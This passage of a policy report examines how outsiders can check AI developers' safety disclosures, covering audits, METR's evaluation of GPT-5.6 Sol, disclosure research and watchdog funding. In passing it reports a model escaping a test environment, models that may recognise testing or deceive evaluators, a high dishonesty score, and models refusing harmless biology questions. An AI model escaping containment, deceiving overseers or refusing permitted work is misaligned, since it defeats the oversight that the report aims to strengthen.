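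Scholl thinks AI could be worse in one respect. People who buy a building usually want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down, but a company that buys AI services might prefer a developer with a lenient auditor, since much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but Scholl says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

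Supporters of auditing have some answers. In Freedman's scheme, the government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that failed to secure its standards. Homewood and colleagues note that companies like to hire reputable auditors, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose standard contracts that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a national body that could strip an auditor of its accreditation. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

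That last rule is the best answer to Scholl, because it removes the incentive he describes. But nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 audit, and Brundage and colleagues don't require outside payment at the two lower levels, so Scholl's objection applies to most audits that a developer could buy today. METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment, although it still depends on developers for access. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom co-wrote the auditing paper, and their organisations would have a larger role if its proposals succeeded.

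### Where outside review is required

Illinois will be the first of the states covered here to require independent audits of large developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a company could comply by reporting that none did.

SB 813 and AB 1405 are California's two laws of September 2026 on standards for auditors. Setting standards doesn't in itself require a developer to hire an auditor, so anyone who cites these laws should check which companies they bind and from what date.

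The voluntary White House accord of 29 September encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had made their own commitments to commission compliance reviews, though Anthropic has since replaced the policy that contained its commitment.

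Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that it will be thorough. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies in 2025 and found that only two called for evaluators to report what access and resources they had. Unless a law specifies what access and resources evaluators must have, a developer may be able to satisfy it with a few weeks of remote testing.

### Reading METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

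On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about two weeks before the model's general release. A lay reader can learn a lot from the evaluation's opening lines and METR's general statement about payment.

| Question | Answer | What it means for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | METR accepts no payment for evaluations | METR had no fee to lose, but it could lose access to future models |
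| What did METR see? | The final model and a "railfree" version, used remotely; the model's unedited reasoning; OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | This is close to AAL-1 |
| For how long? | Outside testing of the model began on 3 June | If METR started no earlier, it had at most 18 weekdays, fewer than the EU Code's 20 |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post | Readers can't assume that METR published everything it wanted to |

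METR began to measure how long a software task the model could complete, using its standard set of tasks. It reported that the result depended heavily on how it chose to score the model's attempts.

The evaluation establishes these points:

- An outside team tested the final version of the model and did not have to rely on OpenAI's scores.
- METR's usual measure doesn't give one dependable number for this model, so a reporter shouldn't quote a figure without the warning.
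- OpenAI had the power to approve the post, and it allowed METR to say so.

It leaves these questions open:

- **Did OpenAI follow its safety framework?** To answer that, METR would have needed records of the company's decisions.
- **Were OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire true?** Using a model remotely can't confirm what a company says about its training or its internal use.
- **Could the model help someone make a biological weapon?** METR's standard tasks involve software.
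- **Does the result apply to the Sol that people use now?** OpenAI introduced an updated version in ChatGPT in August.
- **Could OpenAI contain the model?** Measuring the length of task a model can complete doesn't show whether the company's test environment is secure, and Sol escaped from one in July.

A reporter could fairly write that METR tested the model before its general release, that METR's main measurement depended heavily on how it scored the attempts, and that OpenAI had to approve the post. She could also ask METR whether OpenAI had requested any changes to METR's conclusions, and whether METR was free to answer that question.

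## Writing disclosures that outsiders can use

Outsiders could check more without a specialist if developers wrote clearer documents. The evidence about what would help comes from older AI documents and disclosures in other fields, so not all of it applies to a modern system card.

### What lawyers and campaigners thought of AI documents

Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people who work on AI policy or advocacy, 13 from civil society groups and six from law and regulation. The hour-long sessions took place online between July and October 2023. Participants first listed what they would ask a "magic paper" that could answer any question about an AI system. They then chose one of five kinds of company document, opened a completed example and said what they thought as they read it. Finally, they discussed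 scenarios about how companies could do better.

The choices were Google's Data Cards and Model Cards, Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets and Transparency Notes, and Meta's System Cards. Participants discussed examples that covered face detection, sentiment analysis (software that labels text as positive or negative) and the Instagram feed. Meta's System Card explained how Instagram chooses posts, so it had little in common with the long reports on severe risk that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish under the same name.

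Participants thought such documents were worth having but had many complaints, which Kawakami and colleagues grouped into four barriers to protecting people from harm. One barrier was that companies wrote the documents to serve their own purposes first and the people affected by their systems second. A researcher reading Meta's card found only some of the rules for choosing posts and suspected that companies usually pick harmless examples. The researcher wanted the full list to work out which rules might hurt which groups.

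Selective publication was another barrier. Participants feared that companies would publish documents about their best models and keep quiet about unfinished or controversial ones, where outside criticism would be most useful. One attorney worried that this would also distract civil society groups from the real problems.

Participants also thought that people relied too much on transparency to bring about change. One researcher called transparency the least controversial thing to ask for, and said it often wasn't clear what anyone would do with the information. An attorney who read Microsoft's note on sentiment analysis thought the limitations it listed were so serious that disclosing them was not enough.

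The remaining barrier was that companies used the documents to pass responsibility to users. Microsoft's note explained the choices a system's owner could make, but one participant wanted Microsoft to explain the choices it had already made. Others asked for similar information, such as who had defined the problem and how staff incentives had affected the work.

The study has several limits. Kawakami and colleagues did the research at Microsoft, which produced two of the five kinds of document. Some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the participants may have been more favourable to the industry than their colleagues. Sixteen of the 19 worked in the United States. The study recorded participants' opinions but did not test whether they could find a particular fact or spot a broken promise.

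Most participants were concerned with harm to users and communities, so their wish lists don't show what someone checking a promise about biological weapons would need. But the record of decisions they asked for would help with that too. Outsiders who examined GPT-5.3-Codex could find OpenAI's test results, but had trouble working out why the company had decided that one of its safeguards wasn't necessary.

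### Students looking for hiring audits

New York City has run a larger test of whether people can use a disclosure. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that job seekers were expected to read the audits and consider them when applying, which would push employers towards less biased software.

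For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job seeker would. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding what they wanted. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were.

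The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it carries enough weight in the employer's decisions, and the employer judges this for itself. An employer with no report might have no such tool, have decided that the law didn't apply, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not the ones that don't.

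The published results also looked suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest rate for any group. US officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8, yet auditors in a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

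A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took far more time. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted.

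Even with the reports, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool was fair. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. If all the unidentified applicants in an audit had belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Employers also posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy, so they left it out.

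System cards are much easier to find, because a handful of well-known companies publish them and announce them at launch. Watchdogs also have more than half an hour. But null compliance is common in AI too. If a company promises to add a safeguard when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and the card doesn't mention the promise, a reader can't tell whether the model fell short of that level or the company forgot. Overwriting is also a problem. For example, xAI removed a reference to outside testing from a card without announcing the change.

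### Investors who miss what has changed

American companies with publicly traded shares file a long annual report, the 10-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes in its online database, EDGAR. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counts requests in the database's logs from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average company's report only 28.4 times immediately after it came out. The median company had nine requests on the day of filing, according to a passage of the study quoted in *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018).

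These numbers leave out people who read the same reports through services such as Bloomberg. A small readership may also be enough if those readers are diligent and pass on what they find. *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* (Drake, Roulstone and Thornock, 2015) found that the average user opened EDGAR only a few times a quarter, while a small group used it almost every day.

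But investors as a whole still miss important information. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared each company's reports with those from the year before, for filings from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report had about 44,000 words, slightly more than the card for GPT-6 Astra. Companies that changed their wording substantially tended to have worse outcomes later, including lower profits and bankruptcy. Their share prices barely moved when the report came out and fell only over the following months. An investor who bought shares in the companies whose reports changed least and bet against those whose reports changed most could have earned up to 7% a year more than standard risk factors explain.

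The medical company Baxter is the study's main example. In February 2010 it filed a report that mentioned its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often than the previous one. Baxter had earlier warned of possible "additional charges" related to the pump, and now wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps and, ten days later, that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

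Share prices better reflected changes in a company's report from one year to the next when more investors had downloaded both reports. They also did so when the company made the comparison itself, with a phrase such as "compared to last year".

Investors overlooked these changes in 10-Ks even though they could have made money by spotting them. A watchdog with two employees is likely to do worse, especially since 10-Ks follow a standard order and system cards don't. However, a change in a system card may be less likely to signal bad news. Cohen and colleagues found that 86% of changes in 10-Ks were negative and suggested that this was partly because shareholders sue companies for hiding bad news. AI developers may not face the same pressure, so a changed passage in a system card is worth asking about but isn't evidence of a problem.

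### Audits of social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders an independent auditor's report on whether a company followed the law. AI developers rarely publish such reports. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that the largest platforms and search engines must hire an auditor at least once a year and publish the report. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the report must recommend specific fixes. Zornetta (2026) sees these audits as an answer to an old complaint that platforms' own transparency reports were closer to public relations than accountability.

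The first audits, published in late 2024, were hard to use. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) described the documents as long and often unwieldy. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that without clear standards, an audit's usefulness depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined key terms. Platforms and auditors also left out data, metrics and methods. The European Commission and national regulators spent the next year going through the documents to identify the most common risks (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*).

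Narrow questions are easier to answer from these reports. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how platforms let users label their posts as advertising. All the platforms must follow the same rule, so a reader can look up the same section in each audit. AI developers write their own promises, so a clearer format would make it easier to check each company against its own promises but would not make the companies directly comparable.

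### One row for each promise

These studies suggest that a developer should publish a table listing every promise in its safety framework. Each row would also give the promise's trigger, the test the company used, the result, the decision and the page with the full evidence.

The disputed passage about misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows the difference this could make. To follow it, a reader also needed the framework's cybersecurity table and the card's account of its autonomy tests. The same information fits in one row:

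| Promise | Trigger | Test | Result | Decision | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards for a model that is High for cybersecurity | The framework says "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI says it meant this to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. | Three cyber tests. For autonomy, substitutes such as TerminalBench, because OpenAI has no robust test. | Passed the cut-off on all three cyber tests. No evidence of long-range autonomy. | Treated the safeguards as not required. Monitored internal use after the fact. | Card, section 5.2.1.5; framework, cybersecurity table |

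A reporter can read the row in a minute and see what the argument is about, but not whether OpenAI broke its promise. The row also shows that OpenAI would need to add how many employees make a deployment "large-scale", who made the decision, and when.

A company could hide the dispute by putting only its own interpretation in the trigger column, so it should quote the framework word for word and add any interpretation afterwards. The test column should define its terms and name the measure, because the DSA audits were hard to compare without these details.

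The table should include promises whose trigger did not occur. A row saying "The model scored below the threshold, so this safeguard was not required" would prevent null compliance, because it would show readers that the company had considered the promise. A row for a clear numerical promise can be very short. xAI's row would have shown a limit of 50% on dishonesty, a result of 71.9% and a decision to release the model anyway.

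A table like this could save outsiders a lot of time. The reading plan for September 2026 assumed two hours to check each promise, for a total of 165 hours across the month's seven cards. If the table cut each check to half an hour, the total would fall to 60 hours. Nobody has tested this with readers, and difficult promises would still take longer.

### Changes, weak evidence and a person to ask

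Each new card should list what has changed since the previous model's card. OpenAI and xAI already log edits to individual cards, but a reader also needs to know which tests the company dropped, which ratings changed and which definitions it rewrote. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" alignment risk would belong at the top of the list.

A company could leave awkward changes off the list, so it should also keep every old version at a permanent web address. Cohen and colleagues used the comparison function in an ordinary word processor for one of their measures, and a watchdog with both versions can do the same in minutes. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies use a standard web address for each year's audit and the enforcing agency keep its own copies in a public repository. California could do this for transparency reports.

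The plain summary at the front of a card should state the weakest evidence behind the company's main conclusion. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have written, "We have no robust test of long-range autonomy, so our conclusion relies on substitutes." It disclosed this elsewhere in the card, where a hurried reader could miss it. One of the hiring audits shows what can happen without such a sentence. The vendor claimed the audit had ensured that no bias influenced its tool, although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group.

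A company will be tempted to disclose a harmless weakness. One participant in the study by Kawakami and colleagues noticed this in Microsoft's note on sentiment analysis, which used the phrase "that was awesome" to show that the software could misread tone. The participant suggested replacing it with a crude insult that friends also use as praise, to show how badly the software could go wrong. A developer could avoid this problem by letting its outside testers choose which weakness to report.

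Developers should also publish the card before they release the model. At the rates in the reading plan, the Astra card takes 25 hours to read and check, or just over three days for two people working on it half-time. If OpenAI had published it five working days before the release, those two readers would have had almost two days left to ask questions. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.6, since a preview card was available at least six days before the general release. An urgent update that fixes a safety problem should be exempt, because the delay would leave users at risk.

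Finally, the card should name someone who will answer questions by a deadline, perhaps within two working days. When Wright and colleagues followed up with employers by email, 26 replied. Two of them supplied audit reports, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Even a short reply like that is better than silence, because outsiders can then challenge the company's reason. A deadline would also let a reporter write that the company had failed to answer on time, which is more informative than writing that it "did not respond to a request for comment" sent an hour before publication.

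### What it would cost developers

A developer might object that this takes staff away from safety work. Suppose each row takes four hours, including a lawyer's review, so that ten rows take 40 hours, or one person's working week. An outside group that checks each promise in half an hour instead of two hours would save 15 hours. Three such groups would save 45 hours, more than the company spent. The company's hours are more expensive, but it should already have most of the answers, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how they followed their frameworks.

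If a company published the card early, competitors would learn about the model before its launch. The company could instead give the card to journalists and watchdogs under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. But then the company would decide who gets it, and might leave out its harshest critics.

Legal risk is a more serious objection. A participant told Kawakami and colleagues that a company's lawyers may worry about liability if the company admits it knows of a harm. A row makes such an admission easy to find and quote, and California has already used OpenAI's disclosures against it in court.

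New York's hiring law shows how companies respond when publishing is riskier than keeping quiet. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost an employer far more. At least one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

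A legislature could reduce this incentive with a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they report honestly. For example, the rule could lower the fine for a broken promise that the company disclosed in its own table. The protection should not extend to private lawsuits, or people harmed by a model could lose their claim to compensation because the developer had filled in the table. Making the table compulsory would also help, so that a company could not avoid legal risk by leaving out a row.

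Security concerns are easier to address. A row names a test and gives its result, but it doesn't have to include the questions or explain how to get past a safeguard. If publishing even the result would be dangerous, the company can write "withheld" and name an outside organisation that has seen it, which STREAM already accepts for biology tests. If the company has found a flaw but not yet fixed it, the row can give a date by which the company will publish the details.

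### Boxes that companies tick

Companies can also fill in every column without telling readers anything useful. A participant who read Google's card on face detection thought that companies were releasing powerful technology with little more than thin documentation that "gets the boxes checked". Some of the hiring audits found by Gerchick and colleagues support this concern, because they used randomly generated applicant scores and so could not show how the tool treated real people.

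A table would make some empty answers easier to spot. If the result column contains "satisfactory" instead of a number, a watchdog can mark the promise as "not shown" within a minute. But a lay reader can't tell from a row whether the company chose a bad test. Developers might also start writing promises that are easy to put in a table, such as holding a meeting, and avoid ones that depend on a difficult judgement. The table is therefore much more useful for a compliance review than for an adequacy review.

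Even a clear disclosure may change nothing if nobody acts on it. When Gerchick and colleagues published, they knew of no enforcement action under New York City's hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and reviewed companies' compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The social media company X responded to its DSA auditor's recommendations by hiring a new auditor instead of working to carry them out, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

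In one respect, AI developers risk more from a clear disclosure than employers do. New York's hiring law sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, so an employer can publish a very unequal ratio without breaking that law. But a large developer that breaks a promise in its framework violates SB 53, and a row showing the breach would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case. The Attorney General would still have to bring the case, and the company could weaken the promise before the next release.

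Disclosure can also affect a company before anyone outside reads it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply with the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them.

A table of promises could prompt similar discussions at an AI developer. OpenAI disclosed the ambiguity in its rule on misalignment safeguards almost ten months after publishing the framework. If every system card had needed to state the rule's trigger, OpenAI's staff would probably have noticed the problem months earlier, before they had a model that the rule might cover.

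## Supplying outsiders with expertise, money and AI tools

Clearer documents help only if people read them, and very few people outside companies and governments do so regularly. Other outsiders rely on critics, several of whom work alone or in tiny groups.

### Who does the reading now

The Midas Project, the watchdog that challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, began in 2024 with its founder, Tyler Johnston, as its only full-time employee. When it applied for money on the website Manifund later that year, it had about $50,000 in the bank or in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000, and it wanted another $119,000. Johnston thought $30,000 would be enough to hire a second person. He said he might rather close the group than keep it that small indefinitely, because he expected companies to ignore campaigns like his until the campaigns reached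 a critical mass.

The group has survived, and Gallagher describes its Watchtower dashboard, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group also researches other subjects, including political money, which leaves it less time to examine system cards. In May 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, cited this research in a statement about Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry.

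Stein-Perlman, the founder of AI Lab Watch, wrote on the site that he no longer maintained it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that he had originally wanted the project to attract attention but had realised a few weeks earlier that it was not on track to do so. A reader replied that finding an institution to host it could probably fix this. He wrote his best-known article, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, alone, with suggestions from three other people.

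SaferAI has more staff and has kept going for longer. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had each published a second study of companies' risk management, and SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. SaferAI also helped G42 with its framework, which gives it a conflict of interest. A group that advises developers learns how they work, but it then has to grade its own advice.

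Among newsrooms, specialist outlets have an advantage because their reporters read these documents all year. For example, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had not been able to test the final version properly. A general reporter with one afternoon could easily have read about the fix and missed that nobody outside the company had confirmed it.

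Research institutes also do some of this work. A centre at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared the system card for Claude Fable 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre assessed how open and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models. Unlike a one-person website, an institute like this can assign the next card to someone else if the first reader leaves.

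### Where the money comes from

The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. Its published rule doesn't mention investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* lists Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as the source of a $31,000 grant made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

OpenAI has raised this kind of conflict in its disputes with other critics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the company's attorney Ann O'Leary said she wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors". That is a fair question to ask of any watchdog. In this case, the grant doesn't seem to have led to gentler treatment of Anthropic, since Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings called Anthropic's weakened commitments the most important of its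 four cases.

Outsiders who refuse money that could compromise their independence have fewer sources of funding. Johnston wrote that some institutional funders found his work hard to support because it was so adversarial and carried legal and reputational risks. That made small donations from individuals particularly important, but it is hard to plan a salary around them.

Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, names every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year and gives none of them a right to review its articles. Others could copy this rule. The newsroom does consider donations for coverage of particular topics, so a funder could still influence which subjects it covers.

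A company can also pressure a watchdog that takes none of its money. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics. The subpoena to the Midas Project demanded its communications with journalists and lawmakers, among other records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to Futurism, Johnston of the Midas Project replied that his group had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

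Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, at least at first, but when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Encode, which also received a subpoena, had three full-time staff, according to a post by its general counsel that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*. A lawyer who spent 100 hours answering a subpoena at $500 an hour would cost $50,000, all the money the Midas Project had in 2024.

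### Four kinds of support

Funders and legislators could help in several ways, and each relieves a different obstacle.

| Support | Lack of time | Lack of skill | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared expert desk | Saves each group the search for a specialist | Yes | No, but it can tell a reporter what to request |
| Grants and fellowships | Yes | Slowly, through training | No |
| Legal protection | Saves time otherwise lost to lawyers | No | Yes, if insiders come forward |
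| AI models that read documents | Yes | A little | No |

A shared desk would employ a few specialists to answer questions from journalists and campaigners, such as whether a virology test measures anything useful. A newspaper that needs a virologist six times a year can't justify hiring one, but twenty newspapers and campaign groups together could have enough work for one.

Finding independent specialists for the desk might be hard. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon, could assess models for the US government. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But the same restriction would probably stop their staff from taking a campaigner's questions, so the desk would have to recruit elsewhere.

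Grants give outsiders time to read safety evidence. A fellowship that pays a reporter to cover AI for a year also lets her learn which parts of a card matter, though she will probably never be able to judge a test of RNA design. If the newsroom moves her to another subject when the money ends, its AI coverage loses what she learned. A two-year grant to an existing group would do more to prevent a closure like AI Lab Watch's than a one-year grant to start a new one.

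Legal protection is the only support discussed here that could bring out evidence a company has withheld. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious incidents. An engineer who notices a skipped test may not qualify. A company can also dismiss a protected employee and say the reason is unrelated to her report. Outsiders still can't tell which side is right about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

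Researchers who test released models without permission need the developer to promise not to sue them or close their accounts. Watchdogs mostly need a lawyer and insurance. Several small groups could pay into one legal fund, although an insurer that refuses one of them may also refuse the fund.

### Reading a card with an AI model

An AI model can read a 300-page card in minutes, which makes it the cheapest of these remedies. It can also miss a passage or invent one. A watchdog can guard against this by dividing the work into four steps:

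1. **Extract the promises.** Give the model the safety framework and ask it to copy every commitment word for word, with the page, the trigger and the promised action. Repeat this with a model from another company and combine the lists. Frameworks are usually much shorter than cards, so a person should also read the whole framework and add anything both models missed.
2. **Match each promise to the evidence.** Take one promise at a time and ask for every passage in the card that supports it, counts against it or changes its meaning. Tell the model that "nothing found" is an acceptable answer, or it may offer an irrelevant passage.
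3. **Check the quotations.** Search the saved document for the exact words of every quotation. An ordinary search function does this better than an AI model. If the words aren't there, throw out the quotation.
4. **Have a person decide.** She reads the full paragraph around each quotation and records the promise as kept, broken, not shown or unclear. If the model found nothing, she searches the card herself before writing "not shown".

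The card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the last step matters. If a model returned only OpenAI's opening statement about activating safeguards and missed the admission near the end of the card, OpenAI would appear to have kept the disputed promise. The quotation would still pass the search, because OpenAI did write it. A summary of the framework could also mislead if it left out the words "for large-scale internal deployment".

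Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes a similar division of labour for correcting false claims online. AI models write short notes that add context to a post, and these need the same human approval as notes that people write. The AI drafting saves time, but a watchdog that skipped the approval to save more would publish the model's mistakes under its own name.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for checks of safety frameworks against system cards. Error rates from other fields would be of limited use, because a model that reliably finds dates in contracts might still miss a condition in a table of capability thresholds. But a watchdog can measure the rate itself by running the four steps on promises that two people have already checked and agreed on, without showing the model their answers. It then counts false alarms and missed passages separately. A false alarm wastes perhaps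 an hour of someone's time, while a missed passage can hide a broken promise or lead the watchdog to accuse a company of leaving out something it published.

A small test can be falsely reassuring. If the model makes no errors in 30 checks, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%. (When there are no errors, the highest plausible rate at the 95% level is roughly three divided by the number of checks.) September had seven cards with ten promises each, or 70 checks, so a 10% error rate would mean about seven errors in a month like that. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 checks without an error, or more than four such months of cards.

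People make mistakes on this task too. The two researchers who graded companies on their White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. An imperfect model can still be useful as a second reader, especially for a group that can't afford to hire another person.

### Using a developer's model to examine that developer

The most capable models come from the companies under examination, so a watchdog that uses Claude to check Anthropic's card would want to know whether Claude favours its maker. It could test this by replacing the company's name and model names throughout the card with a competitor's and running the same questions again. If the verdicts become harsher, the watchdog shouldn't use that model for that company. This won't catch all bias, since a model may recognise a card from its style or test results.

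Depending on the terms of the account, the developer may also be able to see the questions a watchdog asks the model, and so learn what the group is investigating before it asks for comment. The model may refuse to discuss the parts of a card about weapons, since some models decline to answer even harmless biology questions, and a watchdog could mistake a refusal for a lack of evidence.

More capable models could raise a harder problem. If a developer's tests fail to detect that a model is deceptive, an outsider who uses the same model to review those tests may miss the deception too. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI models under control, published a critical review of Anthropic's alignment assessments. Its author was unsure whether current methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

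A watchdog can reduce most of these risks by getting the second opinion from a competitor's model or from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the watchdog runs an open-weight model on its own computers, its questions stay private and the developer can't withdraw the model. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the leading models, but a watchdog doesn't need the best model to find a sentence in a document.

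### The case for concentrating on system cards

According to an argument made on the forum LessWrong in 2026, outsiders should even make system cards their main target, because the cards are likely to get worse. Developers won't let AI models write the cards while the models are obviously bad at it, and letting them will do no harm once they are good at it. In between, a busy team may be tempted to use a model that still writes badly enough to mislead readers. Companies may also test an earlier version of a model than the one they release, and rely more on private information as they guard their methods more closely.

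Incentives could do more damage than carelessness. If models become more dangerous, a developer will have to mislead people more to claim that the risk is low. It will also have more reason to mislead them, since a frank model card might prompt a government to slow it down. Outside criticism counters this incentive by making a careless card embarrassing. It may also reach the company's employees, some of whom could sincerely believe in a safety case built on weak evidence.

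This forecast could be wrong. The same AI models could run more experiments and read more test transcripts than people have time for, and a company may put more effort into its cards as more people depend on them. The record so far is mixed. Google provided more detail in 2026, but Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 was shorter. Outsiders have reason to scrutinise the cards either way, because nobody would know whether they were improving or declining without comparing them.

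In the recommended review, the reviewer first checks whether each conclusion follows from the results and whether something else could explain them, such as a model recognising that it is being tested. She then sends each section to the people who know its subject best. If a developer used a test that SecureBio made, for instance, SecureBio can say whether the developer interpreted the score correctly. One person should also keep a public list of possible improvements in order of priority, so that developers don't receive many separate lists.

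Under this argument, developers should also lend reviewers their best internal models, along with the software that lets the models work on long tasks. Reviewers will have less time as development speeds up, and without these loans, a company whose staff use an unreleased model will produce evidence faster than outsiders can examine it. A loan would help most with technical work, such as rerunning an analysis or searching thousands of transcripts. But the developer could ask for confidentiality in return, or end the loan after a harsh review. A reviewer should therefore be able to reach a verdict without the borrowed model, even if that takes longer.

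Concentrating on system cards risks discouraging companies from publishing them, because reviewers can only criticise what a company has published. Suppose one developer admits in its card that it made a mistake in training, and its competitor publishes no card. If the first gets a week of bad headlines and the second gets none, both will learn to publish less. A weak card is better than no card, so a reviewer who criticises the admission should also ask the competitor whether it made the same mistake, and say in the same article if it doesn't reply. Praising the good sections of a bad card helps too. Reporters may resist asking the competitor, since a company's silence rarely makes a story, but it takes only one email.

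### Tests the public can repeat

Even a careful reviewer usually can't confirm that the model a company tested is the one it released. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, faced a similar problem when SpaceXAI asked for help releasing the recommendation system of the social network X. Publishing the system's files could have made fraud easier and would not have proved which system users were getting. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Tang proposes three steps for AI models.

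The developer publishes a hash with each version of a model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The developer also runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which lets others repeat a test later.

Second, the developer runs the tests in its system card inside a sealed section of a computer chip, which records everything that goes in and comes out. The chip then signs the record. This would let outsiders check that the developer had not left out test runs with embarrassing results.

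Third, an independent party holds a copy of the model with the same hash and releases it when a condition agreed in advance is met. The condition could be that public models have overtaken this one in every dangerous ability the developer tracks. Anyone could then rerun the old tests. Until then, the developer could prove mathematically that the model with that hash produced a given output, without revealing the model.

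The first step alone would have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol, the name OpenAI used for two different models in August. If the card had listed one code and the product another, a reporter could have seen in a minute that the card described a different version. She would still have to trust that the product was running the model with the displayed code. Tang's later steps deal with that, but a public release could come years after the launch, so it would be more useful for deterring false claims than for deciding whether to trust a model this month.

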